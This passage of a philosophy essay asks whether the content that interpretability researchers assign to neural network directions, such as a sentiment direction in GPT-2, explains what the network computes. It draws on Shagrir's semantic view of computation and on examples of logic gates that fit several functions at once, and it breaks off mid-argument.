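# Observer-dependent content and the explanation of what neural networks compute

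## What do researchers claim when they say that a network represents a feature?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. They often describe their findings by saying that the network represents something. For example, they may say that a language model represents the sentiment of a sentence, that a game-playing network represents the position on the board, or that a chatbot represents that its own answer is deceptive. Researchers who make such a claim are reporting a pattern in the network's internal numbers and saying what the pattern is about. Some philosophers, including Oron Shagrir, allow that the people who study or use a system may be the ones who give its patterns this content. If so, it is unclear whether the claim can still explain what the network computes.

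### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network is in effect one long arithmetic formula. Its units form layers, and each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs are close to the desired ones. The numbers the units produce for a particular input are called activations. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 dimensions at each layer.

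Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Engineers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds something to it, which *CircuitSteer* (2026), a paper on controlling model behaviour, writes as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the vector on arrival at layer $l$ and $F_l$ is whatever the layer computes. Because the layers work by addition, many researchers expect a property of the text to show up as a direction $v$ in this space. The projection $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$ then measures how far an activation lies along that direction. They call this expectation the linear representation hypothesis, and networks may well hold some properties in other forms.

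### Following one sentiment direction

Sentiment, meaning whether a text expresses approval or disapproval, is a convenient property to follow through the usual steps. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for it in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open models. They wrote a template for a tiny film review ("I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it") and filled the gaps either with words like "incredible" or with words like "horrible". They ran the reviews through the network and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. The simplest of their five methods subtracts one average from the other:

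$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_p - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} a_n$$

$P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative reviews, and $a$ is each review's activation vector. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means that two directions coincide).

So the researchers had chosen the property, its two poles and the words for each before measuring anything. Subtracting the mean activations for any two sets of texts gives a direction, whether the texts are sorted by sentiment, length or the weekday they were written, so the existence of a direction is not by itself evidence that the network represents the property. One of the five methods, k-means clustering, used no labels and split the activations into two groups by closeness. But the researchers had asked for two groups and supplied only strongly positive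 and strongly negative adjectives, so there was little besides sentiment for it to find. Some researchers check for such problems. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated a sentiment direction separately from two halves of its topics and measured how far it overlapped with a direction for sentence length.

A longer vocabulary makes the choice easier to see. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic listed 171 words for emotions. They had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels each emotion, averaged the activations for each word and subtracted the average across all the words. The procedure yielded 171 directions because the list had 171 words. They note that a similar method could extract many other kinds of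 concepts.

When researchers already have labelled texts, they train a probe, a small and usually linear model, to predict the labels from the network's activations. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) gave a probe only each text's scores on eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models. The probe told positive from negative tweets with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger, compared with 53% and 54% using random directions and 91.7% and 93.5% using the full activation vector. The information could therefore be recovered from the activations, but Khan and colleagues note that a successful probe does not show whether the unmodified model relies on it when it answers.

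Averages and probes both need a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not, at least at the start. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list $z$ has far more entries than $h$, and training pushes $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one learned direction. Researchers use a large set of directions because layers seem to represent more properties than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Researchers still choose the size of the set, how sparse $z$ must be and the training text. The learned directions are numbered but not named, so someone has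 to decide, for example, that direction 4,211 is the one for praise.

Researchers name features in different ways. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares a corpus that shows the behaviour of interest with a neutral one and keeps the directions whose average activation rises most. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses labelled datasets to label features, while other researchers ask a language model to write the labels. To check their sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues sampled tokens of web text across the full range of projections onto it and asked GPT-4 to classify them as positive, neutral or negative, with what they call a "cursory" human check. At the far ends of the scale, GPT-4's labels matched the direction on 78% to 89% of tokens, depending on the method. This is decent support, but the researchers chose the three categories, so GPT-4 could not label a token "formal" or "sarcastic".

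In the last step, researchers intervene on the activations and observe how the output changes. They can remove the component along $v$ (ablation), add a multiple of $v$ (steering), or swap in the component from a run on a different text (patching). Tigges and colleagues patched a single direction in one layer of a Pythia model, using pairs of phrases from real film reviews. Patching flipped the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases with a direction trained to produce this effect, in 14.8% with the k-means direction, and in 0.6% with a random one. In another test, ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying reviews.

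When Khan and colleagues removed the whole space that their emotion directions span, accuracy on tweets fell by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points in the two models. But this also disturbed the activations much more than removing a random space of equal dimension, so the comparison needed to control for the size of the disturbance. When they scaled the two disturbances to the same size, removing the emotion space still lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing the random one. On film reviews the difference was about half a point and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

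A person also decides what counts as the effect. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave models good and bad news on the same topic, such as acceptance into a PhD program and rejection from it. He scored the output by comparing the probability of ten positive words, such as "congratulations" and "thrilled", with that of six words he treated as negative ("okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry"). Only "sorry" has much to do with bad news, so the score seems to measure warmth against flatness at least as much as good against bad, although Venkatesh reran the test with three other lists. The good news raised the score and the matching bad news lowered it for 69% to 85% of prompts. He takes this to rule out a model that merely detects the topic, but the model could still be responding to the words "accepted" and "rejected". In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations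 in Large Language Models* (2026), three blinded human raters judged the steered text and unanimously found the intended shift in tone.

Researchers' choices do not make the direction a fiction. Saturn has rings wherever an astronomer points her telescope and whatever she calls what she sees. But it is unclear whether "sentiment" is more like the rings, a property of the thing being studied, or more like the name, a label the observer chose.

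### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the vehicle stands for. For example, the letters g-i-f-t mean a present to English readers and poison to German readers, so the marks alone don't determine the content.

Interpretive content is content that a state has because an observer, designer, user or community assigns it. Many philosophers call this "derived" content. Original content is content that a state has without anyone interpreting it. Human thoughts are the usual candidates, because if they also needed an interpreter, it is hard to see where the interpreting would start.

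A thermometer is a mixed case, because its liquid rises and falls with the temperature whether or not anyone looks, but its scale is a convention. The same height reads 20 in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit. This leaves open whether the column would be about temperature without a scale or a reader. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise an argument by Corey Maley that thermometers and photographs represent in the same way, by preserving a structure of their target. A sceptic can answer that the column also shares its structure with the volume of the liquid, and that it takes a user to pick out temperature.

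In the film-review case, the vehicle is an activation's position along $v$, and the content, according to Tigges and colleagues, is positive or negative sentiment. (*LangFIR* (2026) uses "feature" for a learned direction, while Tigges and colleagues use it for sentiment itself. Below, a feature is the property together with the vehicle that researchers assign to it.) Other contents would fit the toy reviews about as well, such as approval of a film or the likelihood that a word like "great" comes next. It is also not obvious that any such content must be interpretive. Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that the representations in language models have intrinsic as well as derived content.

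### Information, representation and explanation

When researchers say that a network represents X, they may mean that some state of the network carries information about X, that the state represents X, or that its representing X explains what the network computes.

The least demanding claim is that a state carries information about X. This means that the state depends statistically on X, which a probe can establish. But a state carries information about many things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. By this standard, the neuron represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once. The standard also doesn't allow for misrepresentation. If a brain area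 responds alike to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, it carries information about "face or face-like socket", so its response to a socket doesn't count as a mistake.

To represent X, a state has to be about X in particular, and most philosophers also require that it be able to misrepresent X. They disagree on what this takes, but the conference abstract *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* describes wide agreement on two ingredients, a causal link to the world and an information-carrying function that natural selection gave the state. Working scientists often require less. Baker and colleagues find that some require information relevant to the system's goals in a format that later stages could use, which they commonly test with linear decoding. Others require that the system actually use the information, which researchers usually need an intervention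 to show.

Even when a system uses a state, that use does not determine what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the strike at prey, but they still debate whether its states represent frog food or small moving objects. Baker and colleagues conclude that claims about content remain "theory-laden" at this level because they depend on hypotheses about the system's goals. By the same reasoning, if changing the direction flips the network's verdict on a film, we learn that the direction affects the output, but not which of the rival contents it has.

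Explaining the network's behavior by what it represents requires a further claim. Even if the direction represents positive sentiment, we can describe how the network produces "great" using only arithmetic. The projection onto $v$ is large, later weights multiply it, and the score for "great" goes up. Sprevak and Fallon report that John Krakauer and William Ramsey raise a similar objection to neuroscientists, arguing that calling a neural state a causal mediator, without mentioning content, would explain and predict just as much. A defender of content can reply that the arithmetic covers one run at a time, whereas "sentiment" captures what praise for a film and a happy tweet have in common, and why the network answers correctly about both. This reply seems plausible if the state has its content independently of the researchers, but it is harder to assess if they assigned it.

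### One word, several uses

Researchers also say that a whole trained network represents something, much as a climate model represents the climate. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, calls this the relational sense. He distinguishes it from the functional sense, in which activation patterns count as representations because of their effects on behaviour or their role in achieving some goal. On his view, whole networks are highly idealised models of their targets. A network might predict the course of an epidemic well without any internal state that stands for the infection rate. In interpretability, the puzzle about interpretive content concerns a network's internal states.

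Usage varies widely for those states too. *What are we talking about?*, an essay by researchers who disagree among themselves, describes uses of "representation" that range from a mere correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a model of the world that can run without current input. In their *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, Favela and Machery report from a survey of researchers that the concept is unclear and confused. Participants were unwilling, for instance, to say that a brain misrepresents anything. The two have since suggested, according to The Transmitter (2025), that loose usage may be acceptable and may even help people talk across disciplines. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa go further in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, saying that the ambiguity is an essential feature of neuroscience at its present stage and that philosophical analysis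 alone cannot remove it.

In an informal sticker poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which standard they had in mind when they thought about representation and which one they published under. Some thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, or thought in terms of usability but published in terms of information. Nobody reported publishing under a more demanding standard than the one they had in mind. Interpretability papers are sometimes less cautious. Venkatesh, for example, concludes from the output scores alone that the model encodes valence "as a separable internal variable".

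Baker and colleagues also ask who uses a representation. The user is usually the system or part of it, but it can be an outsider. For example, an engineer could record brain waves that represent a thought and use them in a login system only to identify the person. The brain activity would be the same, but its content for the new user would be different. Scientists who study a system mostly try to describe what a state does for the system itself, but they may not succeed with a sentiment direction. Perhaps the content "sentiment" comes from the film reviews, word lists and labels that people supplied. Another community with other lists could then be equally justified in assigning the same direction a different content, even though the weights and outputs would be unchanged. If content depends on the observer in this way, it is unclear how much it still explains about the network.

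## What does Shagrir mean by content that comes from an interpreter?

A laptop calculates salaries because people read certain voltages as digits and certain digits as money. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, accepts that some content comes from people in this way, but he still holds that all computation requires content. He wants to know what laptops, smartphones and brains have in common that stomachs, hurricanes and rocks lack. On his account, a computing system has to implement some formal structure, which means roughly that its physical states and the causal transitions between them correspond to the states and transitions of an abstract machine. Some of its states also have to represent something, and its input-output function has to match a relation between the things its states represent. He calls this match mirroring.

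### Two versions of the semantic view

On the semantic view of computation, what a physical system computes, and whether it computes at all, always depends partly on the content of its states. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, one of the view's main opponents, agrees that people usually use computers to process meaningful symbols, but he denies that the meaning ever helps to determine which computation takes place. Michael Rescorla and, on Shagrir's reading, Tyler Burge hold an intermediate position, on which content matters to the identity of some computations, chiefly those that cognitive scientists study, but not to others.

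Shagrir distinguishes two versions of the semantic view and defends both. In the classification version, content separates systems that compute from systems that do not. In the equivalence version, content helps determine whether two systems perform the same computation. Jerry Fodor, who wrote that there is "no computation without representation", accepted only the classification version, because he thought that computations differ only in their syntax (the form of the symbols, whatever they mean). Shagrir sees little sense in accepting only the equivalence version, because if content always helps to distinguish one computation from another, every computation must have content.

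Shagrir defends the classification version mostly on the grounds that it gets the examples right. It counts laptops and brains as computing because they carry information about things, and it excludes stomachs and hurricanes because they don't. He thinks accounts without content have trouble drawing the same line. Rescorla offers a vending machine as a counterexample. Its three internal states keep track of the coins it has received, and it can follow its transition table without any of those states meaning anything. Shagrir agrees that the machine implements the table but denies that it computes. He says nearly every physical system implements some simple table of this kind, so if that were enough, the word "compute" would add nothing to "undergo a physical process". This is a reasonable reply if you already share his sense of which things compute. A computer scientist who counts the vending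 machine as a small computer probably won't be persuaded, and Shagrir himself says that the examples you start with largely determine the account you end up with.

The classification version also has the odd consequence that interpreting something differently can make it a computer without changing the physical process. For example, if we assigned numbers to the states of a stomach, we could perhaps use it to solve certain equations, and it would then compute, provided it met the other conditions. Shagrir sees nothing wrong with this.

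The equivalence version concerns how to classify a process, and Shagrir leaves the causes of the process to physics. He agrees with his critics that a calculator would still perform the same computation if its digits 0 and 1 came to stand for apples and oranges instead of the numbers zero and one. In his view, the computation depends on which physical states share a content, because this determines how to group them. He argues for this from the fact that one device can implement several abstract machines at once. The physical process inside the calculator would be the same under any interpretation, or under none, and a computational theory doesn't have to mention apples or salaries. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a later comment on the philosopher Frances Egan's work, Shagrir repeats that such theories are formal, but that specific content determines which mathematical function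 a system computes.

### Several sources of content

Shagrir says a state has content when it refers to something, such as an object, a property or an event. The thing may be nearby, far away, imaginary, abstract (like a number) or inside the system itself. He offers no single theory of what makes a state refer. His position, which he calls pluralism, allows different answers about who or what supplies the content and about which facts determine it.

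Some computing systems have interpretive content. Shagrir's example is the laptop, whose user defines, at least in part, what its states stand for. Some of them may stand for chess pieces and others for next month's salaries. Other systems may have original content. Shagrir reports that most people would say this of the brain, and he writes that it "may well be" true. He therefore does not hold that all content is interpretive, but he does not try to prove that the content of brain states is original either. When he answers his critics, he claims only that the semantic view is compatible with brain states having original content.

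Shagrir thinks the facts that determine content may also vary. Cognitive scientists who study reasoning might explain a state's content by its role in an internal model, whereas neuroscientists often appeal to causes. On a causal account, a cell represents your grandmother if it fires only when she comes into view. Shagrir doesn't have to choose between these theories, so the semantic view is hard to refute by attacking any one of them. The drawback is that the view requires a computing system to have content but provides no way to find out whether a given system has it.

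He also sets few requirements for content, a position he calls minimalism and credits partly to Mark Sprevak. Content need not have the structure of a sentence, since cells in the primary visual cortex presumably don't represent anything so elaborate. It need not be mental, so a chess program's states can stand for a bishop without the program having thoughts about bishops. It also need not be internal. Shagrir's example is a network with only an input layer and an output layer, which turns representations into other representations without a hidden layer whose states could represent anything.

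Shagrir is more demanding on one point, because he thinks that content in computing systems is always normative, meaning that a representation can be correct or incorrect. If a horse in poor light triggers my representation of a cow, I have misrepresented the horse. Correlation alone leaves no room for such mistakes, as with the sockets that look like faces. Philosophers usually trace the standard of correctness to a function or purpose. The purpose comes from designers and users in a desktop computer, and may come from evolution or learning in natural systems.

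So interpretive content can be wrong in the ordinary way. If a payroll program shows 3,000 for someone who earns 2,000, it is wrong, because its users intend that number to represent her salary. Whether the number is right depends on what she earns, even though the users decided what it represents. Shagrir does not argue for normativity separately, but says that it follows from his later argument about devices that implement several machines at once. That is not obvious, since the argument depends on which states have the same content, and two states could apparently share a content without either of them being open to error.

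### A community's practice and one person's say-so

An observer, designer or user could be a single person, but an interpretability researcher belongs to a field with shared datasets, control experiments and publication standards. One could therefore attribute the content of a network's states to the field's epistemic practice, meaning the shared methods, standards and aims by which a scientific community makes, tests and corrects its claims. This account would be a reconstruction of Shagrir's view, although some of his published work lends itself to it. He does not give it in the chapters that set out and defend the semantic view. His comment on Egan mentions the philosophers Paul Schweizer and André Curtis-Trudel, who appeal to an explanatory perspective to settle what a system computes, but he lists their answers as alternatives to his own.

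Shagrir distinguishes between depending on people and being open to free interpretation. He compares computers to toasters, chairs and credit cards. Credit cards wouldn't exist without people, but a shopper can't turn a library card into a credit card just by calling it one. He suggests that computational descriptions may face similarly strict constraints, and he cites the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo's distinction between "thin" perspectives, which are relatively unconstrained, and "thick" ones, which are more constrained.

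Shagrir also relies on scientific practice to decide what counts as a computational explanation. Vision scientists explain how a system detects edges by describing a computation, and he treats this as a reason to reject any account on which their explanation is not computational. But here he uses the practice only to decide which explanations to call computational, whereas in the reconstruction it also gives cells and circuits their content.

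On this reconstruction, a state would have a certain content for a community when the community's methods and standards, applied to that state, support assigning that content. Suppose a researcher announces that the sentiment direction in GPT-2 is about days of the week. By the community's standards, her colleagues can write reviews that differ only in the weekday and reject the label if the projections don't change. She can therefore be wrong even if she is sincere, which would be impossible if her say-so were enough to settle the content for her. Everybody in the field can also be wrong, if they have all accepted a label that would fail a test they have not yet run.

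This is ambiguous, however. The community's methods could be evidence about content that the state has independently of them, just as biologists' experiments are evidence about what the frog's brain represents, or the methods could give the state its content. The content is interpretive only in the second case, and then it is harder to say what happens when the community changes its mind. If researchers label the direction "sentiment" one year and "approval of a film" the next, did its content change, or was the old label a mistake? A defender could say that the community's standards fix the content, not its current verdict, so the old label was already wrong by the old standards. This seems right if the field ran a better test, but wrong if it adopted a different aim, such as filtering film reviews, and judged the old label by that aim.

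### Would computation still be objective?

Piccinini objects that whether his laptop is computing seems to be an objective fact that doesn't depend on how an observer chooses to interpret it. But if content is essential to computation and the laptop's content comes from an interpreter, the semantic view seems to imply that whether the laptop computes does depend on the observer.

Shagrir replies that "objective" can mean two things. If it means that people can't assign computations at will, he thinks that his account passes. If it means that computation is independent of observers altogether, he considers the demand too strong and puts two weaker claims in its place:

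- Every computational property of some physical systems, perhaps brains, is independent of observers.
- Some computational properties of every computing system are independent of observers.

A laptop would satisfy the second claim because it implements certain formal structures whatever anyone thinks about it, and engineers can discover which ones. Its users decide that its states stand for salaries. Shagrir adds that Piccinini is in a similar position, because on his account a laptop computes partly in virtue of having the function of computing, and this function depends on the goals of designers or users. Coelho Mollo considers such dependence harmless, since an outside observer cannot choose what the function is. Shagrir answers that the same can hold for content. If the designers and users have settled what the laptop's states stand for, a stranger who reads the salaries as temperatures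 is mistaken.

Colombo (2023), in a review of *The Nature of Physical Computation*, doubts both of the weaker claims. The only example of the first is the brain, and whether brains compute is still debated. On the second, Shagrir holds that a laptop's architecture is inessential to its being a computer and that the content of its data is interpretive, so Colombo finds it unclear which of its computational properties could still be objective. He concludes that the account is "not obviously objective" but "certainly not subjective either".

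Shagrir has an answer to the second doubt, because implementing a formal structure is different from having a particular kind of architecture, and it is still objective. But if a device implements several structures at once and content selects the one it computes, the objective facts only determine which structures are candidates. Whether the device computes addition or another candidate depends partly on its users. This matters in his dispute with Egan, who regards content as a gloss, something that helps people follow a theory without being part of it. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan reports Shagrir's inference that, on her view of content, the computational description of a system would also be partly a gloss. Shagrir presents this as a problem for Egan because she wants computational structures to be as real as maps and written texts. Someone who thinks a laptop's content comes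 from an interpreter faces a milder form of the same problem about laptops.

### Naturalism and the interpreters' own minds

Many philosophers hoped to use computation to explain how there can be minds in a physical world. Roughly, they planned to explain thoughts by the brain's computations, and to explain computation without mentioning anything mental. Piccinini objects that the semantic view makes this circular, because it explains content by computation and then uses content to specify the computation. Sprevak sets out a related worry without endorsing it. If what a brain computes depends on somebody's beliefs and interests, then cognitive scientists who explain mental life by computation are relying on other mental states to explain it.

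Shagrir replies that a theory of the mind can be both computational and naturalistic (free of mental and semantic terms at its most basic level), provided that it also explains the content of the computational states in naturalistic terms. It might appeal, for example, to causal links with the environment or to evolved functions. He thinks that being computational does not by itself make a theory naturalistic. He also doubts that cognitive scientists share the philosophers' plan, since many of them describe computation in terms of information and representation from the start. No existing theory of mental content fully satisfies him, and he finds it very doubtful that we can naturalise the content of the machines we design.

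I think this removes the contradiction but loses part of what the original plan offered, because computation no longer helps explain where content comes from.

The reply also works better for some systems than for others. Nobody tries to explain laptop users' minds by what their laptops compute, so interpretive content in laptops creates no circle. There would be a circle if the content of brain states came from neuroscientists, because we would then have to explain the neuroscientists' thoughts by the computations in their own brains. A language model is like a laptop as long as people only want to know how it produces its answers. If they wanted to use the model's computations to show that it has thoughts, they could not rely on content they had assigned to it themselves.

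A closely related objection is about a regress. Suppose that my laptop's state stands for a salary because I take it to. My taking it that way is itself a state with content. If that content comes from another interpreter, her interpretation also has content that needs a source, and so on. This is not among the nine objections that Shagrir answers in his chapter on the semantic view, though the circularity objection is close to it. His pluralism suggests a reply, though this is again a reconstruction: the interpreter's own states have original content, so the regress stops after one step. This requires at least some of the content of human thought to be original, which is the claim that he reports and finds plausible but does not defend.

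Moving from individuals to a community does not help here. A scientific practice consists of people, and each of them needs contentful thoughts to read graphs, propose labels and agree on tests.

### Where a trained network falls

Shagrir holds that the content of a laptop's states comes from an interpreter and, tentatively, that the content of a brain's states does not. He lets the reader decide about robots. A trained language model is at least as hard to classify, because people designed its inputs and outputs but not its hidden states.

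GPT-2's input and output states have interpretive content in the same way as a laptop's do, because its engineers decided which number stands for which token and that the scores at the end are about the next token. On the semantic view, the network might need no other content in order to compute. Shagrir says that the contents of inputs and outputs are often enough to settle which computation a system performs, and that we have to look at internal states only when they aren't. So a network could in principle compute even if none of its hidden states represented anything. But his two-layer example doesn't show that this is true of GPT-2, because GPT-2 has many hidden layers whose states might represent something.

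If the hidden states have interpretive content, it is difficult to find the right interpreter. The designers chose the architecture and the training objective, but none of them assigned a meaning to the sentiment direction, which emerged in training. The people who use the model see only text. The remaining candidates are the observers who study it. In answering Piccinini, Shagrir could say that an outsider might misinterpret a laptop's states, because its designers and users had already settled what those states stand for. No designer or user has done this for a hidden state. If observers can still get its content right or wrong, the standard has to come from the research community (in which case the reconstruction in terms of epistemic practice would not be optional) or from the network itself.

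The content might come from the network itself if training gave the network's states functions. Shagrir mentions the philosopher Fred Dretske's proposal that a representation's function can come from learning, and training is at least similar to learning. But people chose the training objective, so one could equally say that any such function comes from them.

Dretske also described a mixed case, in which a natural sign has a conventional job. Shagrir cites it as a precedent for conventional systems with some objective properties. A thermometer's liquid tracks the temperature by itself, but people give it the job of telling them the temperature. Similarly, the sentiment direction would respond to praise by itself, and it would acquire the job of representing sentiment when, for example, an engineer built a tool that reads it to flag angry customers. The engineer would then be a user of the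 hidden state and no longer just an observer.

Shagrir allows for an instrumentalist version of the semantic view, on which the content has to be useful but doesn't have to be real. A researcher who regards "sentiment" as a convenient fiction could accept this version, but she would have to say that the computation is no more real than that content.

These options imply different dates for when the sentiment direction in GPT-2 began to represent sentiment. If training gave the direction its content, it already represented sentiment when OpenAI released the model in 2019. If the content came from the researchers, the direction began to represent sentiment around 2023, when Tigges and colleagues published it, although none of the network's weights had changed.

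## Why might content be needed to fix what a network computes?

If the weights and activations of GPT-2 settle what it computes, it makes no difference to the computation when, or whether, its sentiment direction acquired a content. Shagrir thinks that physical facts of this kind leave something open. One device can fit several computational descriptions at the same time, and he argues that the content of its states decides which description gives the computation it performs. His argument has four steps:

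1. A physical system may implement several automata at once. (An automaton is an abstract machine, defined by its inputs, outputs and internal states and the rules that connect them.)
2. When scientists classify a system by what it computes, they may count one of these automata in one context and a different one in another.
3. So something must determine which automaton counts in a given context.
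4. The content of the system's states determines this, at least in part.

He calls step 1 simultaneous implementation. His main critics accept this step and reject only the conclusion about content, as he notes in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), an earlier version of his case.

### Relabelling a gate

A logic gate turns one or more two-valued inputs into a two-valued output. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir describe a device whose voltages fall into either a low range (0–3 volts) or a high one (4–10 volts). Its output is low only if both inputs are low. To treat it as a logic gate, we have to decide which range means true.

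| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |
| high | low | high | T, F → T | F, T → F |
| low | high | high | F, T → T | T, F → F |
| low | low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |

The fourth column is the table for OR, and the fifth is the table for AND. The voltages are the same in both. Logicians call AND the dual of OR, because swapping true and false everywhere turns one into the other:

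$$f^{d}(x_1, x_2) = \neg f(\neg x_1, \neg x_2)$$

With OR as $f$, the right-hand side is $\neg(\neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2)$, which equals $x_1 \land x_2$.

Even ordinary devices can be read as computing different functions. *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019) gives the example of a conventional electrical AND gate, which someone could just as well use to compute OR. The same problem arises in arithmetic. If we read every number $x$ on an adding machine as $2^x$, the sum 2 + 3 = 5 becomes the product 4 × 8 = 32, and the machine multiplies. Slide rules work this way, since the user adds two lengths and reads off a product. But some functions, such as the majority of three inputs, stay the same when we swap true and false.

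### Regrouping three voltage ranges

Shagrir gave the first full version of his argument in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001). The paper's main example is a pair of gates that share two inputs. Input and output voltages can be low (L, 0–2.5 volts), medium (M, 2.5–5 volts) or high (H, 5–10 volts). The first gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The second gate's output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

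To describe the pair in zeros and ones, we can count low as 0 and high as 1, but we still have to count medium as either 0 or 1. Each pair of outputs in the table lists the first gate's output first.

| Inputs | Outputs | If medium counts as 0 | If medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | H, M | 1, 1 → 1, 0 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| H, M | M, H | 1, 0 → 0, 1 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| H, L | M, H | 1, 0 → 0, 1 | 1, 0 → 1, 1 |
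| M, H | M, H | 0, 1 → 0, 1 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| M, M | M, M | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| M, L | M, M | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 1, 0 → 1, 1 |
| L, H | M, H | 0, 1 → 0, 1 | 0, 1 → 1, 1 |
| L, M | M, M | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 0, 1 → 1, 1 |
| L, L | L, L | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 |

If medium voltage counts as 0, the first gate is an AND gate and the second is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. Together they add two binary digits, so 1 and 1 give 10, which is binary for two. If medium voltage counts as 1, both gates are OR gates and the pair doesn't add. When both inputs are at the medium voltage of 3 volts, the same physical event is the addition of 0 and 0 under the first description and two OR operations on 1 and 1 under the second.

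Relabelling could not have produced this result. XOR gives true in two of its four rows and OR in three. Swapping true and false turns three trues into one, but leaves two as two, so no relabelling turns XOR into OR. Papayannopoulos and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of computational indeterminacy. They call the kind that comes from relabelling "interpretative" indeterminacy, and the kind that comes from regrouping physical states "functional" indeterminacy. I will call them indeterminacy of interpretation and of grouping. A single device can have both. Shagrir's second gate, for example, fits four functions:

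| Grouping | Upper range means true | Lower range means true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 and 5–10 volts | XOR | XNOR (true if the inputs match) |
| 0–2.5 and 2.5–10 volts | OR | AND |

Shagrir's claim is much weaker than that of Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that almost every physical system implements every automaton. Their constructions group unrelated physical states together, whereas Shagrir's groupings are unbroken ranges of one voltage, and each description is correct about how the outputs depend on the inputs. Shagrir thinks that most systems may well implement only one automaton of a given size. But he shows that engineers could build a device of any size that implements two, and his argument requires only that such devices be possible.

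### From several descriptions to one

The second step is that we sometimes count only one of the automata. Suppose I add numbers with Shagrir's pair of gates and you add them with a device that has only two voltage levels and implements only the adder. Shagrir expects us to say that our devices perform the same computation, even though mine also implements two ORs. If I used mine for a job that depended on the two ORs, we would no longer say that the computations were the same.

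In 2001 Shagrir made the same point about brains. In his example, Mary and Paul each have a part of the visual system that works out depth from the differences between the images in their two eyes. One neuron in Mary's system happens to have three stable levels, so her system implements an extra automaton. Shagrir thinks vision scientists would, and should, describe both systems in the same way. If they counted every automaton, perhaps no two people's visual systems would compute the same thing, and a theory of vision could not generalise from Mary to Paul.

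Step 3's claim that something further must do the selecting is less obvious. A physicist who notices that a piece of wood and a piece of metal have the same temperature doesn't need an extra fact to single out temperature from their other properties. Shagrir raises this objection himself. He answers that classifying by temperature must group the two pieces together, but classifying by computation could separate two devices that both implement an adder if one of them were serving as a pair of ORs, so implementing an adder isn't enough to count as one.

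For step 4, he argues partly by elimination. The device's own physical properties can't single out one of the automata, because the same properties implement all of them, but content could. If low and medium both stand for apples and high stands for oranges, low and medium count as the same and the first gate is an AND gate. If we move it to a setting where medium and high both stand for oranges, it becomes an OR gate. As with the calculator's digits, all that matters is whether the contents are the same or different.

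Sameness and difference of content can determine how physical states are grouped, but not which group means true. In the two-range gate, high and low have different contents whichever of them means true, so that difference cannot determine whether the gate computes OR or AND. To settle this, Shagrir needs the particular content of each state, for example that high stands for the number one and low for zero. He does appeal to such contents when he discusses gates, but then content has to do more than sort the physical states into groups.

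### A threshold unit and the weights that read it

The same indeterminacy arises for units in a network. Take a unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit fires ($y = 1$) if $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1$ and otherwise stays silent ($y = 0$). If firing means true for the inputs and the output, the unit computes OR, since it fires whenever at least one input does. If silence means true, the unit computes AND. To see this, let $\bar{x}_i = 1 - x_i$ and $\bar{y} = 1 - y$. Then $\bar{y} = 1$ exactly when $\bar{x}_1 + \bar{x}_2 \geq 2$, which requires both inputs to be silent.

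One might expect the weights that read the unit to settle the matter. Suppose the next unit multiplies $y$ by a weight $w$ and adds a constant $b$. Then

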